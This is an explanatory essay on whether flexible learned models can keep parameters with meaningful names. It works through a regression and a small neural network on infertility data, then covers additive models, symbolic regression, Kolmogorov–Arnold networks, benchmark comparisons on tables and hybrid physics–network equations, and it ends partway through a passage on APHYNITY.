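# Clear-box and black-box models: can a flexible learned system keep parameters with names and meanings?

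## What it means for a parameter to have a meaning

A clear-box model, also called a "white-box" or "glass-box" model, is a mathematical model whose designer gave each parameter or variable an intended meaning. A parameter is a number that is set during training and then stays the same for every input. For example, a chemist's equation for a reaction contains a number for the reaction rate, and an epidemiologist's model of a disease may contain one for the effect of age on risk. The opposite is a black-box model, and the usual example is a trained neural network. Anyone who has the file can read the network's millions or billions of parameters (its weights), but nobody knows what any one of them stands for. A hybrid or grey-box model combines an explicit equation, whose parameters have names, with a flexible term, often a small network, that learns the rest from data.

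Networks fit many kinds of data that short equations fit badly, and people increasingly rely on learned models in fields where they want to know the reasons for a result. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives medicine, criminal justice and finance as examples. Researchers have tried several ways to make models more flexible while keeping named parameters. Whether any of them works depends on what it takes for a number inside a model to mean something, which is easiest to see in a model small enough to work through by hand.

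### Two models of the same women

R Documentation's *Infertility after Spontaneous and Induced Abortion* describes a dataset that comes with the statistical language R, taken from an infertility study published in 1976. The dataset covers 248 women, of whom 83 were infertile ("cases") and 165 were not ("controls"). Its input variables, the measured quantities that go into a model, include each woman's age and her number of births, earlier induced abortions, and earlier miscarriages.

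A standard clear-box model for such data is logistic regression. It works with the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a woman is a case, and it builds the logarithm of the odds as a sum with one term per input:

log-odds = −1.15 + 0.040 × age − 0.83 × births + 1.29 × induced abortions + 2.05 × miscarriages + an adjustment for education

A reader can interpret the age coefficient directly. Each additional year multiplies the odds by e^0.040, or about 1.04, whatever the woman's other answers. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.031, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.10 and includes zero, which would mean no effect. A miscarriage multiplies the odds by 7.7.

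In *neuralnet*, Günther and Fritsch (2010) trained a small network on the same data, leaving out the education variable, to demonstrate a software package. Their network has two hidden units between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies the four inputs by its own weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum u through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−u), which gives a number between 0 and 1. This number, called the unit's activation, is computed separately for each woman, while the weights are the same for all of them. If h₁ and h₂ are the two activations, the log-odds are 0.72 − 5.14h₁ + 2.62h₂. The paper prints all 13 of the network's weights, counting the constants.

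| | Regression coefficient | Weight into hidden unit 1 | Weight into hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.15 | 5.59 | 1.06 |
| Age in years | 0.040 | −0.12 | 2.93 |
| Births | −0.83 | 1.77 | 0.26 |
| Induced abortions | 1.29 | −2.20 | −0.12 |
| Miscarriages | 2.05 | −3.37 | −0.03 |

The network has two weights on age, and neither one measures the effect of age on the prediction. The larger, 2.93, feeds into hidden unit 2. For a woman of 26, the sum inside that unit is about 78, and the logistic function of 78 is 1 to more than thirty decimal places. The unit's output is practically 1 at every adult age, so it acts as an extra constant, and halving or doubling the weight would not visibly change any prediction. The other weight, −0.12, has a misleading sign. Age lowers the activation of hidden unit 1, but that unit has a negative weight into the output, so greater age raises the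 odds in this network.

How much the odds rise with age depends on the woman. The slope of the log-odds with respect to age is 0.60 × h₁ × (1 − h₁). Günther and Fritsch call such a slope a generalized weight and print it for six women. For a 42-year-old with one birth and one induced abortion it is 0.149, so the odds rise by 16 per cent a year. For a 39-year-old with six births and two induced abortions it is 0.0004. Günther and Fritsch concluded from a plot that age has no effect, because all its slopes lie near zero. But the plot puts all four inputs on one scale, and a year is a much smaller step than a birth or a miscarriage.

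The network is flexible because the effect of one input can depend on the others. In its predictions for a 22-year-old with one birth, an induced abortion multiplies the odds by 1.4 if she has had no miscarriage and by 12.5 if she has had one. The regression multiplies the odds by 3.6 in both cases, and would need an extra term to give different factors. Günther and Fritsch point out that without a hidden layer, the network would be a regression and its weights would be the regression's coefficients. With a hidden layer, the weights "cannot be interpreted in the same way anymore". Here the added flexibility was not worth that loss. The network fits the data a little more closely, but its Akaike information criterion, a standard score that adds a penalty for every parameter, is 276, compared with 272 for the regression, and lower is better.

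Researchers who study larger networks divide them into components, such as single weights, hidden units, or other pieces described in later sections. They then try to match each component to a concept, meaning a property that people have a word or short description for. Hidden unit 1, for example, combines age, births, abortions and miscarriages. "Reproductive history" might cover all of these, but it may be too loose to be useful. A component is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Large networks have many polysemantic units, possibly because they store more properties than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

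A common way to find out what a component does is ablation, which means removing it or setting it to zero and watching the output, but the result can easily mislead. Hidden unit 2 never distinguishes one woman from another, and replacing its activation with the average would change nothing. Yet setting its activation to zero lowers everybody's log-odds by 2.62 and cuts the first woman's probability from 15 per cent to about 1 per cent, which makes the unit look important.

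None of this required access to anything secret. Some people in AI call neural networks white boxes because anyone who has the weights can read them, edit them, and calculate how changing any of them would shift the output. Nobody can do this with a brain, and it is useful for retraining a network, but it doesn't show what the weights mean. A programmer who has a very large compiled program, but no source code or documentation, can also read every byte and run the program step by step, and may still need months to learn why it does what it does. A page of arithmetic is enough to explain thirteen weights, but nobody has managed to explain billions of them, so a network with open weights is still a black box in the sense used here.

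### What a label adds

The regression looks clear because one of its numbers is labelled "age". John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that such labels explain much less than they seem to. His example, a diagram of five variables joined by arrows, comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of those can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Given probabilities for each arrow, a program can calculate how likely rain is when the pavement is wet, or what would happen if someone switched the sprinkler on.

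If "rain", "sprinkler" and the other names are replaced by random strings, every calculation still gives the same answer. The same code could describe Wentworth's sleep, with season affecting room temperature and exercise, both affecting how well he sleeps, and sleep affecting his work the next day. Calling a variable "rain" is therefore a claim about the world that is not part of the mathematics or tested by it.

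The complaint is older than deep learning. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave their programs flattering names. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he wrote that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether he can still persuade anyone that it understands. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind, which became only "happiness is a G1073" once "state of mind" was renamed.

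Wentworth drew a stronger conclusion than McDermott had. He argued that interpretability consists of connecting a model's internal symbols to things outside it, and that explicit models have no advantage in this task. We are no better at determining whether a node labelled "tree" reliably represents trees than whether a neuron that responds to pictures of trees does. He even thought it somewhat lucky that deep learning had succeeded, because people aren't misled by a label into thinking they know what an unlabelled unit means.

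He is plainly right about the computation, but he passes over the fact that some labels come with a procedure for checking them. Somebody filled in the "Age" column in the infertility data from a questionnaire or a record, and one can go back and check it. This gives the regression no advantage, because the network has the same column. The disputed names belong to quantities further inside the model, such as coefficients and intermediate variables, and there is less to check those names against.

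The natural name for the age coefficient of 0.040, "effect of age on risk", is probably wrong. R Documentation describes the study as matched and the age variable as "age in years of case". In a matched study, researchers choose controls who resemble each case in certain respects, which, as *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?* explains, makes cases and controls similar on the matching variables. If each control's row carries the age of her matched case, as the description suggests, then the design removed most of the age difference from the comparison before anyone fitted a model. The coefficient could come out near zero even if infertility rose steeply with age, and nothing in the fitting would reveal the problem.

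Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, accepted the argument in a reply to Wentworth but thought its title too strong. If one method solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and deep learning needs 5,000, the smaller model is obviously easier to understand. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the smaller model may still be easier to understand in some weak sense, but nobody understands either one. Byrnes argued that explicit probabilistic models look clear today because they typically have only a handful of parameters. Scaled up to general intelligence, they would consist of billions of unlabelled nodes and connections that an algorithm had inferred from data.

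This exchange involves two senses of "understandable" that Lipton had already distinguished. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Byrnes's five unlabelled parameters are simulatable but not decomposable, while a vast diagram with a correct label on every node would be decomposable but too large to step through. Lipton also remarked that a long enough list of rules, or a linear model with enough inputs, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

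Another participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post doubted that people could write the labels in by hand, because a network large enough to be interesting has too many nodes and nobody would write a billion names. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, made a similar point about facts that programmers might enter by hand. Even "tires are usually black" needs qualifying, since there are many types of tire, some are not black, and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. A program that described the world in this much detail would be so long that it too would be inscrutable.

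A researcher in probabilistic programming, the practice of writing statistical models as programs, objected in the same discussion that large, readable models already exist, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for simulating light, and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. Perhaps no single person understands all of any of them, but people can still design and extend them. This is a fair answer to the idea that size alone makes a model opaque. But people wrote those systems, and the researcher conceded that methods for generating such programs automatically were at an early stage. Someone else observed that an explicit diagram, however large and obscure its contents, runs on a known inference algorithm. Discovering that a neural network was running that algorithm would be great progress, but with the diagram we know it from the start. I think this is a good reason to prefer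 explicit structure, even where the labels fail.

However, a designer can't freely choose how many parameters a model has. According to another reply under Wentworth's post, flexible probabilistic models will generally need about as many parameters as deep learning does. The number can be much smaller when people understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything that can be learned from them. The infertility data seem to be noisy in this way, which would explain why seven coefficients did as well as thirteen weights. Neither condition holds for recognising trees in photographs, so a designer who insists on a short list of named parameters for that task should expect lower accuracy.

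### Three questions to ask of a named parameter

If a label is a claim, we can test it, and the example suggests three questions to ask about any named parameter or component.

A parameter with a meaning should track the thing it is named after. The age coefficient probably does not, because of how the researchers chose the controls. What a coefficient tracks also depends on the model's other inputs. Lipton gives the example of a coefficient linking vaccination to the risk of flu, which can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, perhaps because people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine. So "effect of vaccination" is at best the name of a coefficient in one model with one set of inputs. Similarly, a neuron that somebody has called a tree detector may respond to green texture, and to trees only when they have leaves.

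Does the model use the parameter in the role its name suggests? In a regression the formula answers this, since the age coefficient multiplies age and appears nowhere else, but in a network somebody has to find out. The weight of 2.93, for example, is on the connection from age but doesn't affect how the predictions vary with age. In a larger network, a unit might track trees perfectly without affecting anything after it. Ablation can test for this, although setting a unit only to zero can mislead, as it does with hidden unit 2. Researchers have also developed more formal tests.

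Statisticians call a parameter identifiable when the data and the model's assumptions allow only one value for it. The regression's age coefficient has a single best value, but the network's age weights do not. If we reverse the sign of all five weights into hidden unit 1, change its weight into the output from −5.14 to 5.14, and change the output's constant from 0.72 to −4.42, every prediction stays exactly the same. The age weight into that unit could therefore be −0.12 or 0.12, and the model would fit the data equally well. Günther and Fritsch caution that confidence intervals for a network's weights are valid only if the network has no irrelevant units, and that their package prints the intervals whether or not this holds.

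A parameter can pass one of these tests and fail another. The age coefficient has a unique value and a fixed role, but its obvious name is probably false. The chemist's name for a reaction rate in a hybrid model may be correct, but if the network in the same equation can compensate for a wrong rate, the data no longer determine its value.

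## Additive and symbolic models, and what they cost in accuracy

The infertility regression is easy to read because each input adds its own term to a sum, and no other part of the model interferes with that term. It is also rigid, because each term is a straight line. If risk stays level until the age of 35 and then climbs, a single age coefficient can only give a compromise between the two. In 1986 the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani kept the sum and dropped the straight lines. Their generalised additive model has the form

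g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome (a probability if the outcome is yes or no), g is a function the modeller picks beforehand, such as the log-odds, and b₀ is a constant baseline. Each f is a curve that depends on one input and is fitted to the data. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is an ordinary regression. "Effect of age" now names a whole curve that a reader can see on a graph, instead of a number.

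### Learning and reading the curves

The first additive models used splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve from many small decision trees. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the training as a round robin. The program takes one input and fits a small tree to the model's remaining errors, allowing the tree to split only on that input. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve and moves on to the next input. After the last input it starts again, and it may need up to ten thousand iterations. A tree that splits only on age is a step function of age, and a sum of step functions is also a step function, so thousands of trees for age can be drawn as one graph.

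Neural additive models, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced, use a small neural network for each curve. Each network takes in one input and puts out one number, and all the networks are trained together. Nobody knows what the weights inside these networks stand for, but a plot of a network's output against its input shows everything it does, so only the curves need names. Pretrained networks can now also estimate the curves for a new dataset. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) credits GAMformer, from 2024, as the first large pretrained network to take in a table and estimate all the curves in a single pass.

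The best-known example of reading an additive model concerns pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely send home with antibiotics and which they should admit to hospital. About one pneumonia patient in ten died. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) reports that neural networks were the most accurate of the methods the project compared. Another method produced readable rules from the same data. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so these patients got aggressive treatment, often in intensive care, and fewer of them died. The team chose to use logistic regression on patients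 instead of the neural network.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) fitted additive models to the pneumonia data and found the asthma pattern again, this time as a separate term. For a yes-or-no input like asthma, the "curve" is two points. Suppose, for illustration, that the point for "yes" lies 0.5 below the point for "no" on the log-odds scale. The model then multiplies the odds of death by e^−0.5, or 0.61, for every asthmatic, whatever their age or blood pressure. A patient with a 10 per cent risk without asthma would have a 6 per cent risk with it.

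This term describes the data correctly, but a hospital that acted on it would send asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept them alive. The label "asthma" covers both the disease and the care that patients with it received. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) addresses how to put reliable error bars around such curves, but these show only how much a curve might vary from sample to sample, so a narrow interval around the asthma term would have made acting on it look safer.

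The additive form makes it possible to notice the problem and repair it. A doctor can set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it, without changing the other terms. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would work less well, because columns correlated with asthma, such as wheezing, could pick up the same effect. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) turns this kind of editing into a procedure. Its method first trains the most accurate EBM it can, and then experts remove or add terms, accepting that the result may be less accurate. The neural network of the 1990s had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, but it had no asthma term to edit, and nobody could tell what other patterns like this it had learned.

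### Products and duplicates

An additive model cannot let one input change the effect of another, as the small network did with abortions and miscarriages. The loss of accuracy can be total, for example when two independent inputs are each equally likely to be 1 or −1 and the outcome is their product, y = x₁ × x₂. In any additive model, the predictions for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) must have the same total as the predictions for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because both totals contain the same four curve values and the constant twice. The true totals are 2 and −2, so no additive model can predict all four outcomes correctly.

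The best additive model predicts 0 every time. Any sum of curves s(x₁, x₂) is uncorrelated with y here, so the average squared error is 1 plus the average of s², which is lowest when s is 0. The minimum error of 1 equals the variance of y, so the model explains none of that variance, even though a simple rule determines y exactly from the two inputs.

For this reason, EBMs usually include some pairwise terms, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a reader can inspect as a coloured map with one input on each axis. One such term solves the problem above. But if the outcome is the product of three inputs, even all the pairwise terms together explain nothing. A table with 100 inputs has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, which is too many to read, so the designer has to choose a few. Pairwise terms also make the single curves ambiguous, because one can move any part of the age curve into a map of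 age and births without changing a prediction, unless the software fixes a convention. As *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes, additive models lose accuracy on data where complicated interactions dominate, but they remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

Inputs that nearly duplicate each other can make a model's named parameters misleading without making its predictions less accurate. Suppose a clinic weighs every patient on two scales, A and B, whose readings never differ by more than 0.1 kg. One model adds 0.02 to the log-odds of some disease for each kilogram on either scale. A second model adds 0.10 per kilogram on scale A and subtracts 0.06 per kilogram on scale B. The two models' log-odds never differ by more than 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008, so the odds differ by less than 1 per cent, too little to detect with any realistic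 amount of data. Yet the second model's graph for scale B shows weight as strongly protective. On that graph, someone who weighs 100 kg appears to have about a sixth of the odds of someone who weighs 70 kg.

The same is true of curves. Adding any wiggle to the curve for A and subtracting it from the curve for B leaves the predictions nearly unchanged. Statisticians call this concurvity, and Julien Siems and colleagues (2023) proposed a training penalty that discourages it by making the terms less correlated. An EBM would probably split the effect about evenly between the two scales, because it takes tiny steps and visits each input in turn. Both remedies give tidier graphs by preferring one of the many solutions that fit, so the training method determines the choice rather than the patient data. Milder cases, such as weight and waist size, are common in real tables. In the terms of the previous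 section, the curve for each of these inputs has a fixed role in the model but may not be identifiable.

### Formulas and stacked curves

A person who saw the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ would write down "x₁ × x₂". Symbolic regression searches for such formulas automatically. PySR, a widely used program, keeps a population of candidate formulas. It changes them at random by swapping an operation, replacing part of a formula, or combining two formulas. It also adjusts the constants in each candidate and keeps the candidates that predict well for their length. It finally returns the best formula found at each length, and the user or a fixed rule selects one.

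The resulting formula is often short enough to work through by hand, but it is not automatically a clear-box model, because its constants have no names. Somebody has to work out whether a constant of 9.8, for example, is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula may also be one of several that fit the data. If each input is either 1 or −1, the formulas x₁ × x₂, x₁ / x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − 1 always agree, but for inputs of 2 and 4 they give 8, 0.5 and 17. A preference for short formulas would rule out the last one, but the data give no reason to choose between multiplication and division.

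*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such formulas predict. It compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. It left out artificial datasets because many come from physics equations that a formula search could reproduce exactly. For numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked above all other methods, but a test on the scores found no significant difference between EBMs and PySR. PySR did well on small and strongly non-linear datasets, but its relative performance fell as the number of rows grew. More search time did not help. The formulas stayed very short even on large datasets, and Billa and colleagues suspect that the rule for choosing among them penalized length too heavily. PySR also used its full five minutes every time, while ordinary regression was among the fastest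 methods.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are meant to combine readable curves with the full flexibility of a neural network. They are named after a 1950s theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that any continuous function of several variables, on a bounded region, can be built from addition and functions of one variable. An additive model applies one curve to each input and adds the results. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network computes several such sums, applies a further curve to each, adds these up, and can repeat this over many layers. Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced the networks in 2024, using splines for the curves, and presented readability as one of the main attractions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, lists them among the methods for interpretability by design.

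Multiplication is again a good test. A network with two layers can compute x × y exactly, because

x × y = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The first layer forms the sums x + y and x − y, so every curve in it is a straight line. The second layer applies a parabola to each sum. But it is equally true that

x × y = (x + y)²/2 − (x² + y²)/2

and this gives a different network, in which one of the two curves leaving x is a parabola. Someone who studied that parabola might conclude that x has a U-shaped effect. In fact, for any fixed y, the output rises or falls with x in a straight line, and whether it rises depends on the sign of y. The two networks make identical predictions from different curves, so none of the curves shows "the effect of x".

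Each curve in the stack is still easy to look at, but only the first layer has named inputs. Curves further up operate on unnamed sums, as the hidden units of the infertility network did. The number of curves also grows quickly. An additive model with 10 inputs has 10 curves, whereas a stacked network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 sums each, and one output has 210. Liu and colleagues recommend removing unimportant curves and replacing the rest with familiar functions such as sines and squares. When this works, the result is a short formula that is readable because of the pruning. Runpeng Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of both kinds of network in *KAN or MLP*, giving them the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. Ordinary neural networks generally did better, except at reproducing formulas.

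### The argument over accuracy

Researchers have disagreed for at least 25 years about whether a readable model has to be less accurate. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described two camps in his profession. Most statisticians, he wrote, assume an equation for how nature produced the data, estimate its parameters, and draw conclusions from them. A small minority treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases. Breiman sided with the minority, arguing that if the assumed equation imitates nature poorly, its parameters describe only the equation. He also thought that simplicity and accuracy usually conflict. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests, which average many trees, F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

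Others doubted that simple models lose so much accuracy. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The paper advises analysts to start with a linear model or a small tree, move to an additive model if necessary, and measure the improvement at each step.

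In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for using readable models instead of training a black box and explaining it afterwards (post hoc). She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it. If the explanation sometimes disagrees, it is wrong for some people, and a defendant or patient can't tell whether he is one of them. One of her examples of a readable model is a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, which predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used.

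Rudin's argument that simple, accurate models should usually exist starts from the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within some small margin of the lowest achievable. If very many different models perform almost equally well on a dataset, a simple one is likely to be among them. Noise makes this more plausible, as the infertility data suggested, and she and her colleagues have since argued that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon sets.

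Even a large set of accurate models may contain no additive one. When y is exactly x₁ × x₂, countless networks and formulas predict it perfectly, but the set contains no additive model unless the error margin is at least the entire variance of y. So Rudin's argument is a reason to search for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one in a particular form.

Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon", taking it from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and he drew a less comfortable lesson than Rudin's. Suppose an analyst wants the best regression with 5 of 30 available inputs. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and several may fit within 1 per cent of the best while using different inputs. The analyst's conclusions about which inputs matter would then depend on which of these models was chosen. Having many near-best models makes it likely that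 a simple one exists, but it also makes the names in that model less trustworthy. Anyone who uses Rudin's argument to justify a readable model should look at several of the near-best models before believing what one of them seems to show.

Rudin and five co-authors went further in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), calling the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate readable model a false one. They wrote that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data. They also observed that benchmarks usually keep the data and the scoring rule fixed, whereas in practice people look at a first model, find mistakes in the data or the goal, and try again. The pneumonia project supports this point. The neural network had the best score on the test patients, but they had all received the usual treatment, so the score could not show what would happen if the hospital changed the treatment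 in response to the model.

### Comparisons on tables in 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies support the view that readable models lose little accuracy. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) focused on additive models and concluded that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 classification datasets by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EBMs had the highest average at 0.9188, ahead of LightGBM at 0.9174 and XGBoost at 0.9168, two black-box methods that add up many larger trees. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM led with 0.9094, and the other two scored about 0.908. Differences this small would rarely matter in practice.

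EBMs compare less favourably in a larger benchmark, *TabArena* (2025), which ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo rating. As in chess, a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. With careful tuning and averaging over several trained versions, EBMs scored 1,292, LightGBM 1,532, and the neural network RealMLP 1,569. EBMs also took longer to tune and train than LightGBM, at about 1,330 seconds per 1,000 rows against 420, but they made predictions faster.

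Since then, the strongest results have come from tabular foundation models. Developers train these networks in advance on a vast number of tables, most of them artificial. A user supplies rows with known outcomes and rows without them, and the network predicts the missing outcomes without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a company report on one of these models, includes the full TabArena ranking of 99 entries. The ratings below are for tuned and averaged versions of the first four methods and default versions of the last two, which are foundation models. The final column shows how much lower, on average, the best method's error on each dataset was than the listed method's.

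| Method | All 51 datasets | 13 with a numerical outcome | 38 classification datasets | Gap to the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 435 | 1,070 | 33.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,150 | 1,302 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 1,515 | 1,416 | 17.1% |
| RealMLP | 1,476 | 1,670 | 1,464 | 15.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 2,144 | 1,845 | 7.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 | 4.4% |

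Companies that sell or promote such models have a stake in these figures. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developers' own report, gives that model 1,866 points, close to the 1,859 in the table. Ratings from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable because they depend on which other methods are included.

Elo ratings count wins but ignore their size, which explains part of the disagreement with the studies that found no trade-off. The overall ratings imply that LightGBM beats an EBM on about 71 per cent of datasets, but their errors are much closer, at 17.1 per cent from the best for LightGBM and 20.6 per cent for the EBM. The gap also depends on the kind of outcome. LightGBM's implied win rate is about 66 per cent on classification datasets and 89 per cent on those with a numerical outcome. Rudin's rearrest example and the 40 datasets with tiny AUC differences are all classification problems, where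 additive models lose the least accuracy. However, only 13 datasets have numerical outcomes, and their ratings have wide margins of error.

The claim that most algorithms perform similarly on tables was more defensible in 2021 than it is now. According to the table, Kumo-Tabular should beat a tuned EBM on about 98 per cent of datasets. On average, the best method on each TabArena dataset had 14.4 per cent less error than the EBM in June 2025, and 20.6 per cent less in the 2026 ranking. Some of that increase may come from having more entries, since the best of 99 benefits more from luck. But the wider gap also weakens the Rashomon argument as applied to additive models, because the Rashomon set consists of models close to the best. If a new method lowers the best error by a tenth, an additive model may drop out of the set.

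An EBM is still a strong choice for users who need to inspect and edit a model. It is far better than a linear model, and its error on most tables is not much higher than that of boosted trees, which were the standard choice for years. It is now measurably less accurate than the best black boxes, but foundation models may help recover some of this accuracy. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to choose the pairwise terms of an additive model, which remains readable and makes the predictions itself.

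### Pixels and words

All these comparisons use tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* makes this condition explicit, stating that a model whose parts have intuitive explanations needs individually meaningful inputs, which excludes anonymous or heavily processed ones. The brightness of one pixel in a photograph fails the condition because the pixel may show a cat's ear in one picture and a wall in the next. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel, even though the picture still shows the same cat. A curve for that pixel would be almost flat, and we could learn nothing about cats from its shape.

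An additive model's failure with products is a serious problem for images. If −1 stands for a black pixel and 1 for a white one, the product of two neighbouring pixels is −1 where there is an edge between them and 1 elsewhere. An additive model therefore cannot detect edges, which are among the simplest features an image model needs. Pairwise terms could detect them, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 1.2 billion pairs, and recognising an ear requires combining many more than two pixels.

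Words carry more meaning than pixels, and a spam filter that adds up a score for each word can work reasonably well. But in an additive model, the scores for "good" and "not bad" must have the same total as the scores for "bad" and "not good", so the model cannot rate the first two phrases as praise and the other two as criticism. Longer texts depend on word order and context in ways that no manageable list of word pairs could cover.

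Image networks deal with this by building more useful quantities in successive layers. JPT's *Deep Learning Doesn’t Need To Be a Black Box* describes how the lower layers typically respond to corners and edges, and the higher ones to faces, objects or whole scenes. It also warns that a network may learn the wrong feature, such as a logo that appears in the corner of every cat picture in the training set. A designer who wants names in such a model has to attach them to activations inside the network, as concept bottlenecks do, and then check whether a unit labelled "cat" is responding to the logo instead.

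## Equations with a neural network added to them

Scientists who study pendulums, reactors or epidemics often start with an equation that already explains most of what they see, and its parameters have names. A textbook pendulum has one such parameter, its natural frequency, which sets how fast it swings. A real pendulum also loses energy to friction. A hybrid model of it keeps the textbook equation and leaves the friction to a neural network:

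dx/dt = f(x; θ) + g(x; φ)

Here x is the state of the system, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and dx/dt is how fast that state changes. The equation f contains the named parameters θ, such as a friction coefficient or a growth rate, and the network g has weights φ. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues trace such models to the early 1990s, when researchers trained networks to predict the unknown parameters of physical models (*Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, 2020).

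Because the neural network g can take almost any shape, a hybrid model can represent a product of two inputs, which an additive model cannot. But g can also fit the effect that the parameter θ is supposed to describe, in which case θ may no longer measure that effect.

### Fitting the equation and the network together

*Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning* (2020) introduced the name "universal differential equation" for any differential equation that contains a universal approximator, a function flexible enough to imitate nearly any other. To fit one, a program starts with guesses for θ and φ. A numerical solver starts from a measured state and uses f + g to move forward in small time steps. The program compares the resulting path with the measured one, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, and adjusts θ and φ together. It repeats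 this many thousands of times. The networks are usually small. In *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, Loman and Baker (2025) used at most 12 hidden units. They started each fit from 100 to 400 different sets of guesses because a single run can get stuck at a poor solution.

The network can also replace one piece of the equation, such as the unknown rate of a single reaction, or supply a named parameter that drifts over time. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) recommends the drifting parameter as a good compromise between flexibility and interpretability, but the parameter can lose the meaning its name implies. For example, if a network supplies the "decay rate" w(t) in the equation dx/dt = −w(t) × x, setting w(t) to −(dx/dt)/x at every moment reproduces any smooth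 positive curve, whether or not anything is decaying.

Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, put equations inside a variational autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses each example into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the example from them. Some of these numbers are named physical quantities that feed into an equation, and added trainable networks supply what the equation lacks. The encoder estimates the named quantities separately for each example, so they are activations rather than parameters, but they can lose their meaning in the same way. If the added networks can rebuild the examples without the equation, the physical quantities can take any values. Takeishi and Kalousis therefore added penalties during training that limit how much these networks do.

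### One dataset, many values of θ

The difficulty arises even without a differential equation. If the data follow y = 2x exactly, the model y = θx + g(x) fits them perfectly with θ = 2 and g(x) = 0, but also with θ = 5 and g(x) = −3x, or with θ = −100 and g(x) = 102x. All these versions make the same prediction for every x, so θ is not identifiable, and more data would not help. The value a program returns will depend on its starting guesses and how it searches.

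Yin and colleagues dealt with this through a method called APHYNITY, which looks for the θ and g that reproduce the data while keeping the average squared size of g as small as possible. In practice, the program minimises the size of g plus a multiple of the prediction error, and it raises the multiple during training, gradually forcing the model to fit the data well. For the data y = 2x, the smallest g that fits is zero, which requires θ to be 2.

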